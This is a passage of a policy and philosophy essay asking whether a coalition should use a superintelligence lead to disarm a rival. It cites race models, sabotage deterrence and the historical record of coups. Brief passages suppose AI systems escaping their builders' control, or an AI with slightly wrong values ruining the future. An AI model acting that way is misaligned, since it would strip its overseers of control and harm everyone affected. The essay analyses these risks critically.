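It is hard to block this reasoning without accepting something implausible. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living at all is less than one in 10^21. They prove that any theory must be *reckless*, giving up a sure good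 of any size for a tiny chance of a big enough one, or *timid*, sometimes refusing any gain, however large, to avoid a slight loss of probability. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't obviously help. They argue that, on the common approach that weighs moral theories by expected utility, someone who gives reckless theories any credence at all must act recklessly. This is awkward for cautious actors, who are unsure which theory is right.

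But recklessness alone doesn't favour seizing power. The dying patient trades something certain for a long shot, whereas the coalition risks the same enormous future whichever option it picks. Multiplying every value in the model by a trillion leaves the break-even point at 0.68. Huge stakes do outweigh everything the model leaves out, such as the rights of the people the coalition would disarm, so even a one-in-a-million advantage in the odds would be decisive. The coalition can't measure its odds that finely. An error of one percentage point in *h* changes the value of seizing by nearly 0.004, almost four thousand times that advantage. A coalition that strictly maximised expected value would still act on its best guess, but the unilateralist's curse gives it good reason to lower that guess, probably by far more than one in a million.

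Higher stakes also make it more dangerous for an actor to overrate its own safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers who could each deploy AGI, and adds a "saviour premium" to the reward for going first. The premium is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by how much more likely a developer thinks it is than its rival to build a safe AGI. Suppose deployment costs 10 and a developer gives itself a 60 per cent chance of building a safe AGI. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it will deploy once the AGI is worth about 16.7. If it gives the rival only a 50 per cent chance and expects a catastrophe to mean a loss of 50, it will deploy at about 8.3. If the loss would be 100, it will deploy an AGI that is worth nothing, purely to keep the rival from going first. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival therefore becomes more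 willing to risk a catastrophe the worse it expects one to be, even though it may have imagined the ten-point difference.

### Unsure about values, sure of itself

In these figures, the coalition values its own permanent rule at 0.4 and its rival's at 0.1, even though it is unsure which values are right. If it has no idea whose values are better, the two numbers should be about the same. Raising the rival's number, *v*, to 0.4 moves the break-even point from 0.68 to 0.88.

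The coalition can defend some of the gap without claiming to know the answers. Perhaps the rival would torture its critics and the coalition would not, which matters on nearly every moral view. The coalition's open-mindedness doesn't help defend the gap, because it already counts towards *h*. Since *w* applies only when the coalition has kept power for good, its willingness to leave questions open must have ended by then. So *w* measures the conduct of rulers who refused to step down, or who pushed aside colleagues who would have stepped down.

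Such people may be worse than average. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that people willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. He allows that a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone, and might behave better once secure. He is writing about a person or small group seizing power for themselves, so the worry applies less to a dozen elected governments when they act than to whoever later controls what they built. If the coalition halved *w* to 0.2 for this reason, it would need *r* to be above 0.77.

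## Does trying to take power first provoke the danger it is meant to prevent?

The break-even figures so far assume that the rival doesn't react. It would probably learn something about the coalition's plan and respond by working faster, hiding its laboratories or striking first. Suppose its response raises the chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.6. With the other figures as in the original case, seizing power is then worth about 0.29 instead of 0.39. Seizing power is then better than holding back only if the rival's chance of otherwise taking over is above 0.79, up from 0.68. The plan might also raise that chance, if the rival starts racing only when it sees the coalition racing.

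### How fear spreads between rivals

Political scientists call this kind of problem the *security dilemma*. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis wrote that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before 1914, for example, a British navy strong enough to protect the country's food imports was also strong enough to blockade Germany. Two states can therefore arm against each other even though neither wants a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

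The coalition's plan does badly on both counts. A system that can disable a rival's machines overnight gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. Outsiders also can't tell from the system whether its owners want to keep questions open or rule the world.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed a more acute form of the problem, the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Fearon's gunslingers would each gain something by shooting, whereas Schelling's example is an armed householder and an armed burglar who would both be happy for the burglar to leave. Either may still shoot because he guesses that the other is about to. Schelling asked whether this kind of guessing could magnify a temptation that was too small to cause an attack by itself.

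Some invented numbers show how it might. Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half the chance it thinks the other side has of attacking. If both judge each other correctly, each ends up with a 10 per cent chance of attacking. If a surprise attack becomes more valuable and each side adds four-fifths instead of half, the chance rises to 25 per cent, even though neither side has any more reason of its own to attack.

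### What a race for superintelligence would invite

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to proposals for an American project to build superintelligence first. They grant the proposals' main premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises, if true, make a race extremely dangerous.

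For the military premise to hold, the new system would have to make its owner much stronger very quickly, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual gain. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose this protection might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

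The racing country could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't know what superintelligence would do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the country would have no reason to hurry. It could try to keep the project secret, but its rivals could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. If the rivals held off because they expected to win, the race would be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

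If a rival's spies can copy the system, the racing country loses its lead. But if the country prevents theft, an attack may be the rival's only remaining way to stop it. Moving all the work to one heavily guarded site would make the system harder to steal but easier to bomb.

Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could build a healthy lead, "cash in" part of it to make the technology safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this plan works only if China lets the United States finish. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

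Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over a computing project that looks harmless. But governments sometimes take enormous risks to stop a shift in power. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

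Simulation games provide a little evidence. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players who were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The organizers thought that real states in that position would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected their independence. But the players faced no real losses from war, and the organizers wrote the rules, so the sessions are better evidence that people think of attacking than that governments would do it.

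Even if nobody attacked, the project's owners would still have to control the machine they had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the military premise is true, losing control is both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. A machine that can defeat the great powers' armies can also defeat its owner's. And if its abilities grow fast enough to outpace every rival, its builders will have little time to check whether their controls still work. A race would also draw researchers away from safety.

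Even if the builders keep control of the machine, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country has over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier. The public would have had little chance to impose limits, because the builders would have worked quickly and in secret. In the break-even model, this lowers the chance that the coalition will later reopen the future.

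### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy of using the threat of attack to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state seeking such control should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres, and that no major power would try if they all knew this. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

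This would let the coalition stop its rival without ruling anybody, and it would let the rival stop the coalition the same way. It also implies that an attempt to take power first would probably fail.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think that deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects deserves study, but doubt that it would be stable. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without giant data centres, which are the easiest targets, so sabotage could only delay superintelligence. Projects may also become so secure, with AI systems finding and fixing their own weaknesses, that only missiles could stop them. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system at a particular site might then fire on it and start a nuclear war. The threat also deters only governments that already believe in it, and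 because AI keeps improving, those governments would have to keep agreeing on how much progress was too much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a race also makes nuclear war more likely, and they can't say which danger is greater. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to solve the safety problems or to negotiate.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Many people who favour racing think governments are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game both sides would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing create a *trust dilemma* instead. Each side does best if both hold back, but prefers to race if it expects the other to race.

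In the paper's printed table, a lone restrainer gets 2 and a lone racer gets 0. Those numbers appear to be swapped, because they would make restraint always the better choice, which contradicts the paper's account of the game. With the two numbers exchanged, one side's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is greater than 1/9, so a government could be fairly sure that its rival was cheating and still do better by holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, because they would only need to keep each side's confidence in the other's restraint above that threshold.

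The low threshold depends on the payoffs in the table, however, where being the only one to hold back is slightly worse than a race. A government that dreads permanent foreign rule might value holding back alone at −10 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. It would then need *p* to be above 11/19, or about 58 per cent, to hold back. People who warn about superintelligence often make a mutual race look worse, which favours restraint, but also make defeat look worse, which favours racing.

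The game is a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Suppose a government's leaders value mutual restraint at 10, sole control of superintelligence at 15 and losing control of it at 0. If they think they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, racing alone is worth 12 to them, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think the chance is 60 per cent, racing alone is worth 9 and they are in a trust dilemma, though restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half.

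The game depends partly on technical facts, such as whether builders can control the machine and whether rivals can detect and stop the project in time, and partly on what the leaders want. Two cautious actors would probably be in a trust dilemma, since neither wants to rule the other. It would be a terrible waste if they raced because each mistook the other for a fanatic. A value-confident actor may think no shared future is as good as one it controls. Its citizens might prefer mutual restraint, but they may have no say.

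The two sides can therefore have different incentives. If the rival would race whatever the coalition intended, the coalition can't stop it just by proving good faith. It would have to change what the rival gains from racing, for example by making the rival's project likely to fail or by offering it a share of the benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal its work, or stay close enough behind to defend themselves.

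They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with these numbers any doubt about the rival is still a reason to race. Racing alone now only equals mutual restraint, but racing is still better than restraint if the other side races. They also argue that cooperation would bring its own benefits, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so none of these thresholds is an estimate.

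Max Tegmark goes further in his objection to the entente, arguing that neither side would keep control of its AGI. If he is right, this is what he calls a suicide race, and a government has nothing to gain from racing even if it is sure that its rival will. Some readers of his essay replied that Amodei and his allies fear lasting dictatorship more than loss of control. Tegmark answered that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. In his view, both sides could keep building powerful tools that they knew how to control, and nuclear deterrence would still protect them from each other. His argument is persuasive if control is impossible. But a government that thinks its engineers have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control will not see the race as suicide, and Tegmark can't prove that estimate wrong.

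### What the formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such races, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can grow as more teams join and become more hostile to one another. It also grows as the teams learn more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. If the rival is equally well informed, better intelligence about it might therefore help the coalition decide whether to act but also make the race more dangerous.

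In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a contest between two states in which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control and ruins both countries. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely and takes everything is worth 0. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured on the same scale.

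In their formulas, two equally capable states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent. When *C* is below about 1.6, the extra chance of winning is worth the risk, and both states race. When *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma, and the formulas show how confident each state must be that the other will pause before it pauses too.

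| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | Pausing pays if the chance that the rival pauses is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never pays |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | Always pays |

If the loser keeps a little of the prize, so that losing safely is worth 0.3, the two boundaries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Governments are therefore more likely to race if they believe the winner will take everything, and speeches about winning or losing the whole future encourage that belief.

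The coalition is ahead of its rival, however, and the model has a separate result for unequal states. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause while the other state races. The leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and it avoids the danger its own haste would add. The state behind races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". The leader's restraint does not lead its rival to hold back, but a strong leader may still have good reason not to race against a rival that will.

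The model leaves out much of what worries Katzke and Futerman. Its two states cannot attack, steal or sabotage, each decides only once, and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The "pause" is less than a moratorium, because if both states pause, one still ends up with superintelligence, and the model assumes that it does so in perfect safety. The 15 per cent risk estimate is based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

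Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see the cost as higher. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. But most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the model for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the conditions for a pause hold today is "a separate question".

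Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the moratorium model and the 2026 paper on the triple risk, so these recent papers are not entirely independent. Two of the moratorium model's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These connections don't affect the mathematics, but they are a reason to look closely at the assumptions.

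### Harm from the intention alone

Rivals can react to a plan long before anyone carries it out. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch made this objection to Yudkowsky's proposal for a pivotal act. He argued that nobody could build an organization capable of forcibly shutting down every other AI project without frightening the people it might shut down. Other laboratories would trust it less, share less with it and hurry to protect themselves, even if it never built its AGI. He preferred that developers demonstrate dangerous AI abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He also suggested that humanity as a whole should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency.

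One commenter replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. That might be so much harder that acting alone was still the better choice, even if it frightened rivals. Several commenters noted that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite a pandemic and plenty of ideas for regulation. Since demonstrations and warnings had not worked there, they doubted that these would work for AI, where the danger is harder to see and the profits are much larger.

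This is a fair challenge to Critch's optimism about governments. But his critics also had to show that an organization acting alone could succeed, and other commenters doubted that one could, since it would have to hold off every government.

Another commenter proposed a middle way in which nobody would start a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but well-meaning people who found themselves with the power to do so would use it. He argued that this norm needn't start a race, because good people would be equally happy for any other good person to act. That requires good people to recognize one another. And if a government heard that every careful laboratory intended to disarm the world if it ever got the chance, it would have reason to treat them all as threats.

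The same problem affects the whole argument for taking power first as a protective measure. If a cautious coalition publicly accepts that whoever holds back will lose, its rivals can infer that it intends to use its lead to take power. They would be even more alarmed if the coalition kept this view secret and it leaked.

A mistaken belief that there is a race can also start one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat, sometimes out of self-interest. They note that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. But if American leaders keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, China may decide that it has to compete. The evidence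 about China is fairly weak, because a secret programme would also leave little public trace.

### If the rival races anyway

Supporters of acting first can answer that some rivals would race without being provoked. If a rival is already racing as fast as it can and will continue whatever the coalition does, the coalition would give up its chance of winning by holding back, without slowing the rival down.

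There is some historical evidence that a rival may race even if the other side holds back. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. But Ken Alibek, who had helped run that programme, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, and the treaty had no inspections that could have shown them otherwise. So even a rival that seems to race regardless may be reacting to what it thinks the other side is doing.

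Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is *certain* to race no matter what. They say no real opponent is like that. That dismissal is too quick, because a government can be nearly certain to race for domestic reasons. It may want to use AI to control its own population, as the coalition's rival apparently does, or its companies may expect enormous profits.

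The reply holds if the coalition's conduct makes no difference to the rival. The rival must already be working at full speed and be unable to gain much by stealing the coalition's work. Offers of inspection, threats of sabotage and promises to share the benefits must all have failed, or be sure to fail. The coalition must also be more likely to prevent a disaster by competing than to cause one by hurrying. Katzke and Futerman give an example that meets this last condition. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But the example leaves out the risks of war and of dictatorship at home. If those add more than ten percentage points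 to the risk of building, holding back is the better choice.

Even when all of this holds, competing with the rival is easier to justify than attacking it. A government may be certain to build AI for its own police and army but not certain to go to war, and an attempt to disarm it could provoke it into war.

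## Do people who take power to protect a free order give it back?

If the coalition disarms its rival without starting a war, the outcome depends on whether it later reopens the future. The chance that it will was important in the break-even model, but it was only a guess. Arguments about how total power affects the people who hold it, and the record of soldiers who seized power in democracy's name, provide some basis for a better guess.

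### Distrust without a stopping point

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far people should distrust one another's values. He starts from an argument about AI, which Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value. Two sets of values can agree about nearly every choice that comes up today and still disagree completely about the best possible universe. In a later lecture, Carlsmith gives the example of libertarians and utilitarians, who might support many of the same policies now but would create universes with very little in common if each could rearrange every atom. So an AI with almost the right values, and enough power to pursue them to the limit, might produce a future that is worthless to humans.

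This argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy for people to live inside machines that simulate perfect experiences, and Yudkowsky lists that as one way for the future to lose its value. If small differences in values are fatal, those friends, and almost anyone else, would be as dangerous by Yudkowsky's standards as a badly built AI once they had enough power. Somebody who reasons this way ends up trusting only themselves, and then not even their future self. Carlsmith's imaginary reasoner concludes that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator", because a book or a love affair might change what they care about.

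Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He is showing where the premises lead without qualification. One way to avoid the conclusion is to claim that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but he thinks this claim is convenient and still needs a defence. A reader of the essay objected that the reasoning proves too much. Every newborn dilutes everyone else's share of power and will grow up with slightly different values, yet hardly anyone thinks they would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion. This is a good objection to distrusting people merely because they are different, but a weaker one to distrusting a dictator, because population growth doesn't put anyone in charge of everything.

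The coalition could also say that small differences among its members needn't be fatal, because it only wants to stop others from closing off the future, not to rearrange atoms. But the people who hold its power in fifty years will have read different books and fought different elections. If the coalition trusts them anyway, it is willing to give total power to people whose values it doesn't know, and it should explain why nobody outside the coalition deserves similar trust today. If it doesn't trust them, it has to bind them to its present opinions, which is a kind of lock-in.

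Carlsmith would worry less about whose values are right and more about the balance of power. He points out that people have never shared one set of values, and that checks and balances have mostly kept them from having to learn what their neighbours would do as dictators. Because people with no power tend to suffer when everyone powerful is indifferent to them, he thinks goodness needs some hard power behind it, but not that it needs to rule. In another essay, which he summarizes in his introduction to the series, he looks to the liberal practice of agreeing on boundaries and leaving people alone within them, though he doubts this is enough to ensure a good future.

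This supports a coalition that arms itself and leaves other countries alone. But Carlsmith concedes that AI might destroy the balance of power he relies on, and the coalition expects that to happen within two years. If holding only a share of the world's power won't protect anyone by then, his alternative isn't available.

### How guardians change

The selection argument also applies inside the coalition. If actors who hold back lose to actors who don't, officials who want to keep control should usually beat colleagues who want to give it up. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) describes several such disputes among soldiers who had just taken power. After the Egyptian coup of 1952, General Muhammad Naguib said that his first measure would be to recall the old parliament. He lost a power struggle to a younger officer, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who ruled until he died in 1970. In Turkey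 in 1960, General Cemal Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government and prevailed over some younger officers who wanted to stay and reform the country. Even so, the junta hanged the prime minister it had overthrown and gave its members seats in the senate for life, and the army forced out elected governments again in 1971 and 1980.

Rulers also stop hearing criticism. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). This is a serious handicap for a guardian, whose hardest decision is when to stop. To decide that, the coalition would need to know whether other countries still contained dangerous fanatics and whether its own supervision was making more of them. It would get most of its information from frightened governments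 and from inspectors whose jobs depended on the danger continuing.

Leaving office can be dangerous too. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch 2023) cites Michael Miller's finding that only 2 per cent of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead because of it within a year, compared with about 37 per cent of those who lose power irregularly. Yahya Jammeh, who took power in the Gambia in 1994, lost an election in December 2016 and at first accepted the result. A leading member of the winning coalition then said that Jammeh would be prosecuted, and within days Jammeh rejected the result. He left the country only in January 2017, when troops from neighbouring states were crossing the border.

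Fear of punishment doesn't always keep rulers in power. If a ruler expects to be overthrown, losing an election may be the safest way out, and Miller argues that democratic reform can be a leader's "salvation rather than sacrifice". Many coup leaders are in this position. Fewer than half last two years, and fewer than a quarter last six. But a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to fear being overthrown. Its leaders would face prosecution only if they stepped down, and the charges would be serious if they had disarmed half the world by force.

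### Are taking power and imposing values separate acts?

Defenders of acting first can reply that taking power doesn't commit a coalition to imposing its values, because the two are separate decisions. Goemans and Marinov built a model of coups around this distinction. Earlier scholars had mostly ignored it, assuming that soldiers take power in order to keep it.

In the model, soldiers who have succeeded in a coup choose between holding elections and trying to stay. Staying is worth 1 to them if it works and 0 if it fails. Elections are worth something in between, depending on how close the typical voter's wishes are to their own. If elections are worth 0.6, soldiers with a 50 per cent chance of holding on to power will call them, while soldiers with the same values but a 95 per cent chance will stay.

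Taking power and keeping it are separate decisions, but the same conditions affect both. A weak state, for example, is easy to capture, and it is easy to keep because few strong organizations exist to demand elections. Goemans and Marinov write that they know of no argument that any factor makes coups easier but staying in power harder. In the coalition's case, the lead in AI that lets it take power would also raise its chance of keeping power to nearly 100 per cent.

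The model assumes that soldiers never prefer elections to ruling securely. A sincerely cautious actor might prefer elections, and it would then step down even if its hold on power were secure. But only its motives would make it do so, and they would have to survive internal rivalry, flattery and the fear of prison.

### What soldiers did after promising elections

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) calls a coup *promissory* if its leaders say they are defending democracy and promise elections. She and her assistants collected the statements soldiers made after overthrowing democratic governments between 1946 and 2014. Her *Supplemental Material* (2016) shows that about a third of the statements made before 1989 promised a return to democracy, as did 11 of the 13 made afterwards.

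Bermeo then examined the aftermath of twelve promissory coups between 1990 and 2012. In Haiti, the soldiers never held the promised elections, and foreign intervention restored the elected president. The other countries did hold elections, after five months in Honduras and more than six years in Fiji. The coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Only Lesotho, where the soldiers' opponents won, ended up with substantially better political and civil rights. Twelve cases are not many, and some of these democracies were in trouble before the coups. Fiji has also improved since Bermeo wrote. Frank Bainimarama, who led the 2006 coup, gave up office after losing an election in 2022.

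Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, are more hopeful. In an earlier working paper, they examined more than 200 successful and failed coups between 1960 and 2001. Most successful coups before 1990 left their leaders durably in power, while 74 per cent of those after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to outside pressure, since Western donors could insist on elections once the Soviet Union stopped financing foreign governments. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections, although aid had made no difference before 1990.

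A competitive election within five years is a fairly low standard. When soldiers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012, *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, cited this research as grounds for some optimism because Mali relied heavily on Western aid. Mali did hold elections the next year, but soldiers overthrew the winner, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, in 2020. Bermeo describes Keïta as a longtime favourite of the military. According to Miller, half of all transitions to democracy that follow coups fail within ten years.

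Many people would say the fairest test is a coup against a dictator, since the soldiers are not destroying a democracy. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues studied 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. Before 1990, 14 per cent of successful coups against dictators led to democracy within two years, and from 1990 onwards 40 per cent did. But in both periods at least half produced a new dictatorship, and repression tended to increase when that happened. When the researchers compared each dictatorship with itself over time, they found a clear link between coups and new dictatorships but no statistically significant link between coups and democracy.

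Miller reanalysed the data and found that coups did make democracy more likely. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to compare each dictatorship only with itself or with the other dictatorships that the same country has had. Neither side claims that coups usually lead to democracy.

Dahl and Gleditsch suggest that the average combines two different kinds of coup. They looked at every country from 1950 to 2019 and asked whether a large non-violent campaign for regime change had taken place around the time of a coup. In countries that were not already democracies, their estimates imply that a successful coup without such a campaign lowers the democracy score, which runs from −10 to 10, by about 1 point in the first year, while a successful coup with one raises it by about 1.7. When democracies are included, the predicted rise is only about 0.1. Popular pressure therefore seems to help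 most when soldiers overthrow a dictator, and much less when they overthrow an elected government.

The legal scholar Ozan Varol has made the best-known case for such coups, in a 2012 article and then a book, *The Democratic Coup d'État* (2017). He argues that a coup can be democratic if a respected army overthrows an authoritarian ruler who has refused to leave despite persistent popular opposition, and then soon hands power to elected leaders. He expects the soldiers to use the transition to write some of their own preferences into the constitution. This is a reasonable account of some coups, but it is little help to somebody deciding whether to support one, because they can't know until afterwards whether the army will hand over power. The article's main examples were Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011, but in 2013 the Egyptian army removed the country's first freely elected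 president.

### Portugal, Algeria and Egypt

The Portuguese officers who overthrew a 48-year dictatorship in April 1974 at first wanted to end the country's colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, not to establish democracy. Some were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared that they would set up a dictatorship of their own. But crowds filled the streets, and the country elected a constitutional assembly within a year. Dahl and Gleditsch describe how large anti-communist demonstrations in 1975 strengthened the moderates in the army. A military council kept the power to block laws until politicians abolished it in 1982.

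Algeria in 1992 is a much closer parallel to protective preemption. The Islamic Salvation Front had won 188 of the 231 seats settled in the first round of a parliamentary election and was about to gain a majority. Some of its leaders had condemned democracy as un-Islamic, and its opponents feared that this election would be the last. The army forced the president to resign, and the new authorities cancelled the second round and banned the party. Perhaps 150,000 people died in the civil war that followed. In 1995 a retired general whom the army had already installed as head of state won a presidential election, and the state of emergency lasted until 2011. The officers had said they were saving democracy, but they didn't restore it. Nobody can know how the Front would have governed, so defenders of the coup can still say that it prevented something worse.

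Millions of Egyptians demonstrated against President Mohamed Morsi in the summer of 2013, and many welcomed the army when it removed him. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi promised early elections. Six weeks later, security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp of Morsi's supporters in Cairo. Sisi became president in 2014 with about 97 per cent of the vote, and constitutional changes in 2019 allowed him to stay in office until 2030. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states had offered the new government $12 billion right after the coup. An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) argues that coup leaders with such backers can more easily resist pressure for democracy from others.

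Crowds supported the soldiers in both Portugal and Egypt. In Portugal, people could still protest against what the soldiers were doing, and the officers were too divided to ignore the protesters. The Egyptian army stayed united and cleared the streets.

### The juntas of the Sahel

Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in several countries in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. They all promised a transition.

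| Country | Takeover | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, with a second coup in May 2021 | Elections by February 2022 | In July 2025, an appointed legislature gave General Assimi Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election |
| Chad | April 2021 | A transition of 18 months | General Mahamat Déby won a presidential election in May 2024, and parliament removed term limits in October 2025 |
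| Burkina Faso | January 2022, with a second coup in September | Elections by July 2024 | In May 2024, a national conference extended the junta's rule by five years |
| Niger | July 2023 | A transition of no more than three years | In March 2025, General Abdourahamane Tiani began a renewable five-year term and dissolved all political parties |

The rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger said they had to defeat jihadist insurgents before they could hold elections. The danger was real, but it also gave them a reason to stay as long as they failed to remove it. The coalition would have the same excuse, because it could never rule out that other fanatics were gathering strength.

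Outside pressure worked less well than it had in the 1990s. The three juntas gained Russia as an ally, and in January 2025 they left the West African bloc that had tried to hold them to their timetables. Niger had been one of the success stories. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) reports that General Salou Djibo held elections after his 2010 coup there, but only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. The democracy he restored lasted twelve years.

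### How far the record applies to the coalition

An optimist could put the coalition's chance of reopening the future at 74 per cent, the share of coups after 1990 that led to elections. A pessimist could put it at 20 per cent, because 40 per cent of coups against dictators in that period led to democracy and half of such transitions fail within ten years. With the original figures, seizing power is the better choice in the break-even model if the rival's chance of otherwise taking over is above 0.49 on the optimist's estimate, or above 0.72 on the pessimist's.

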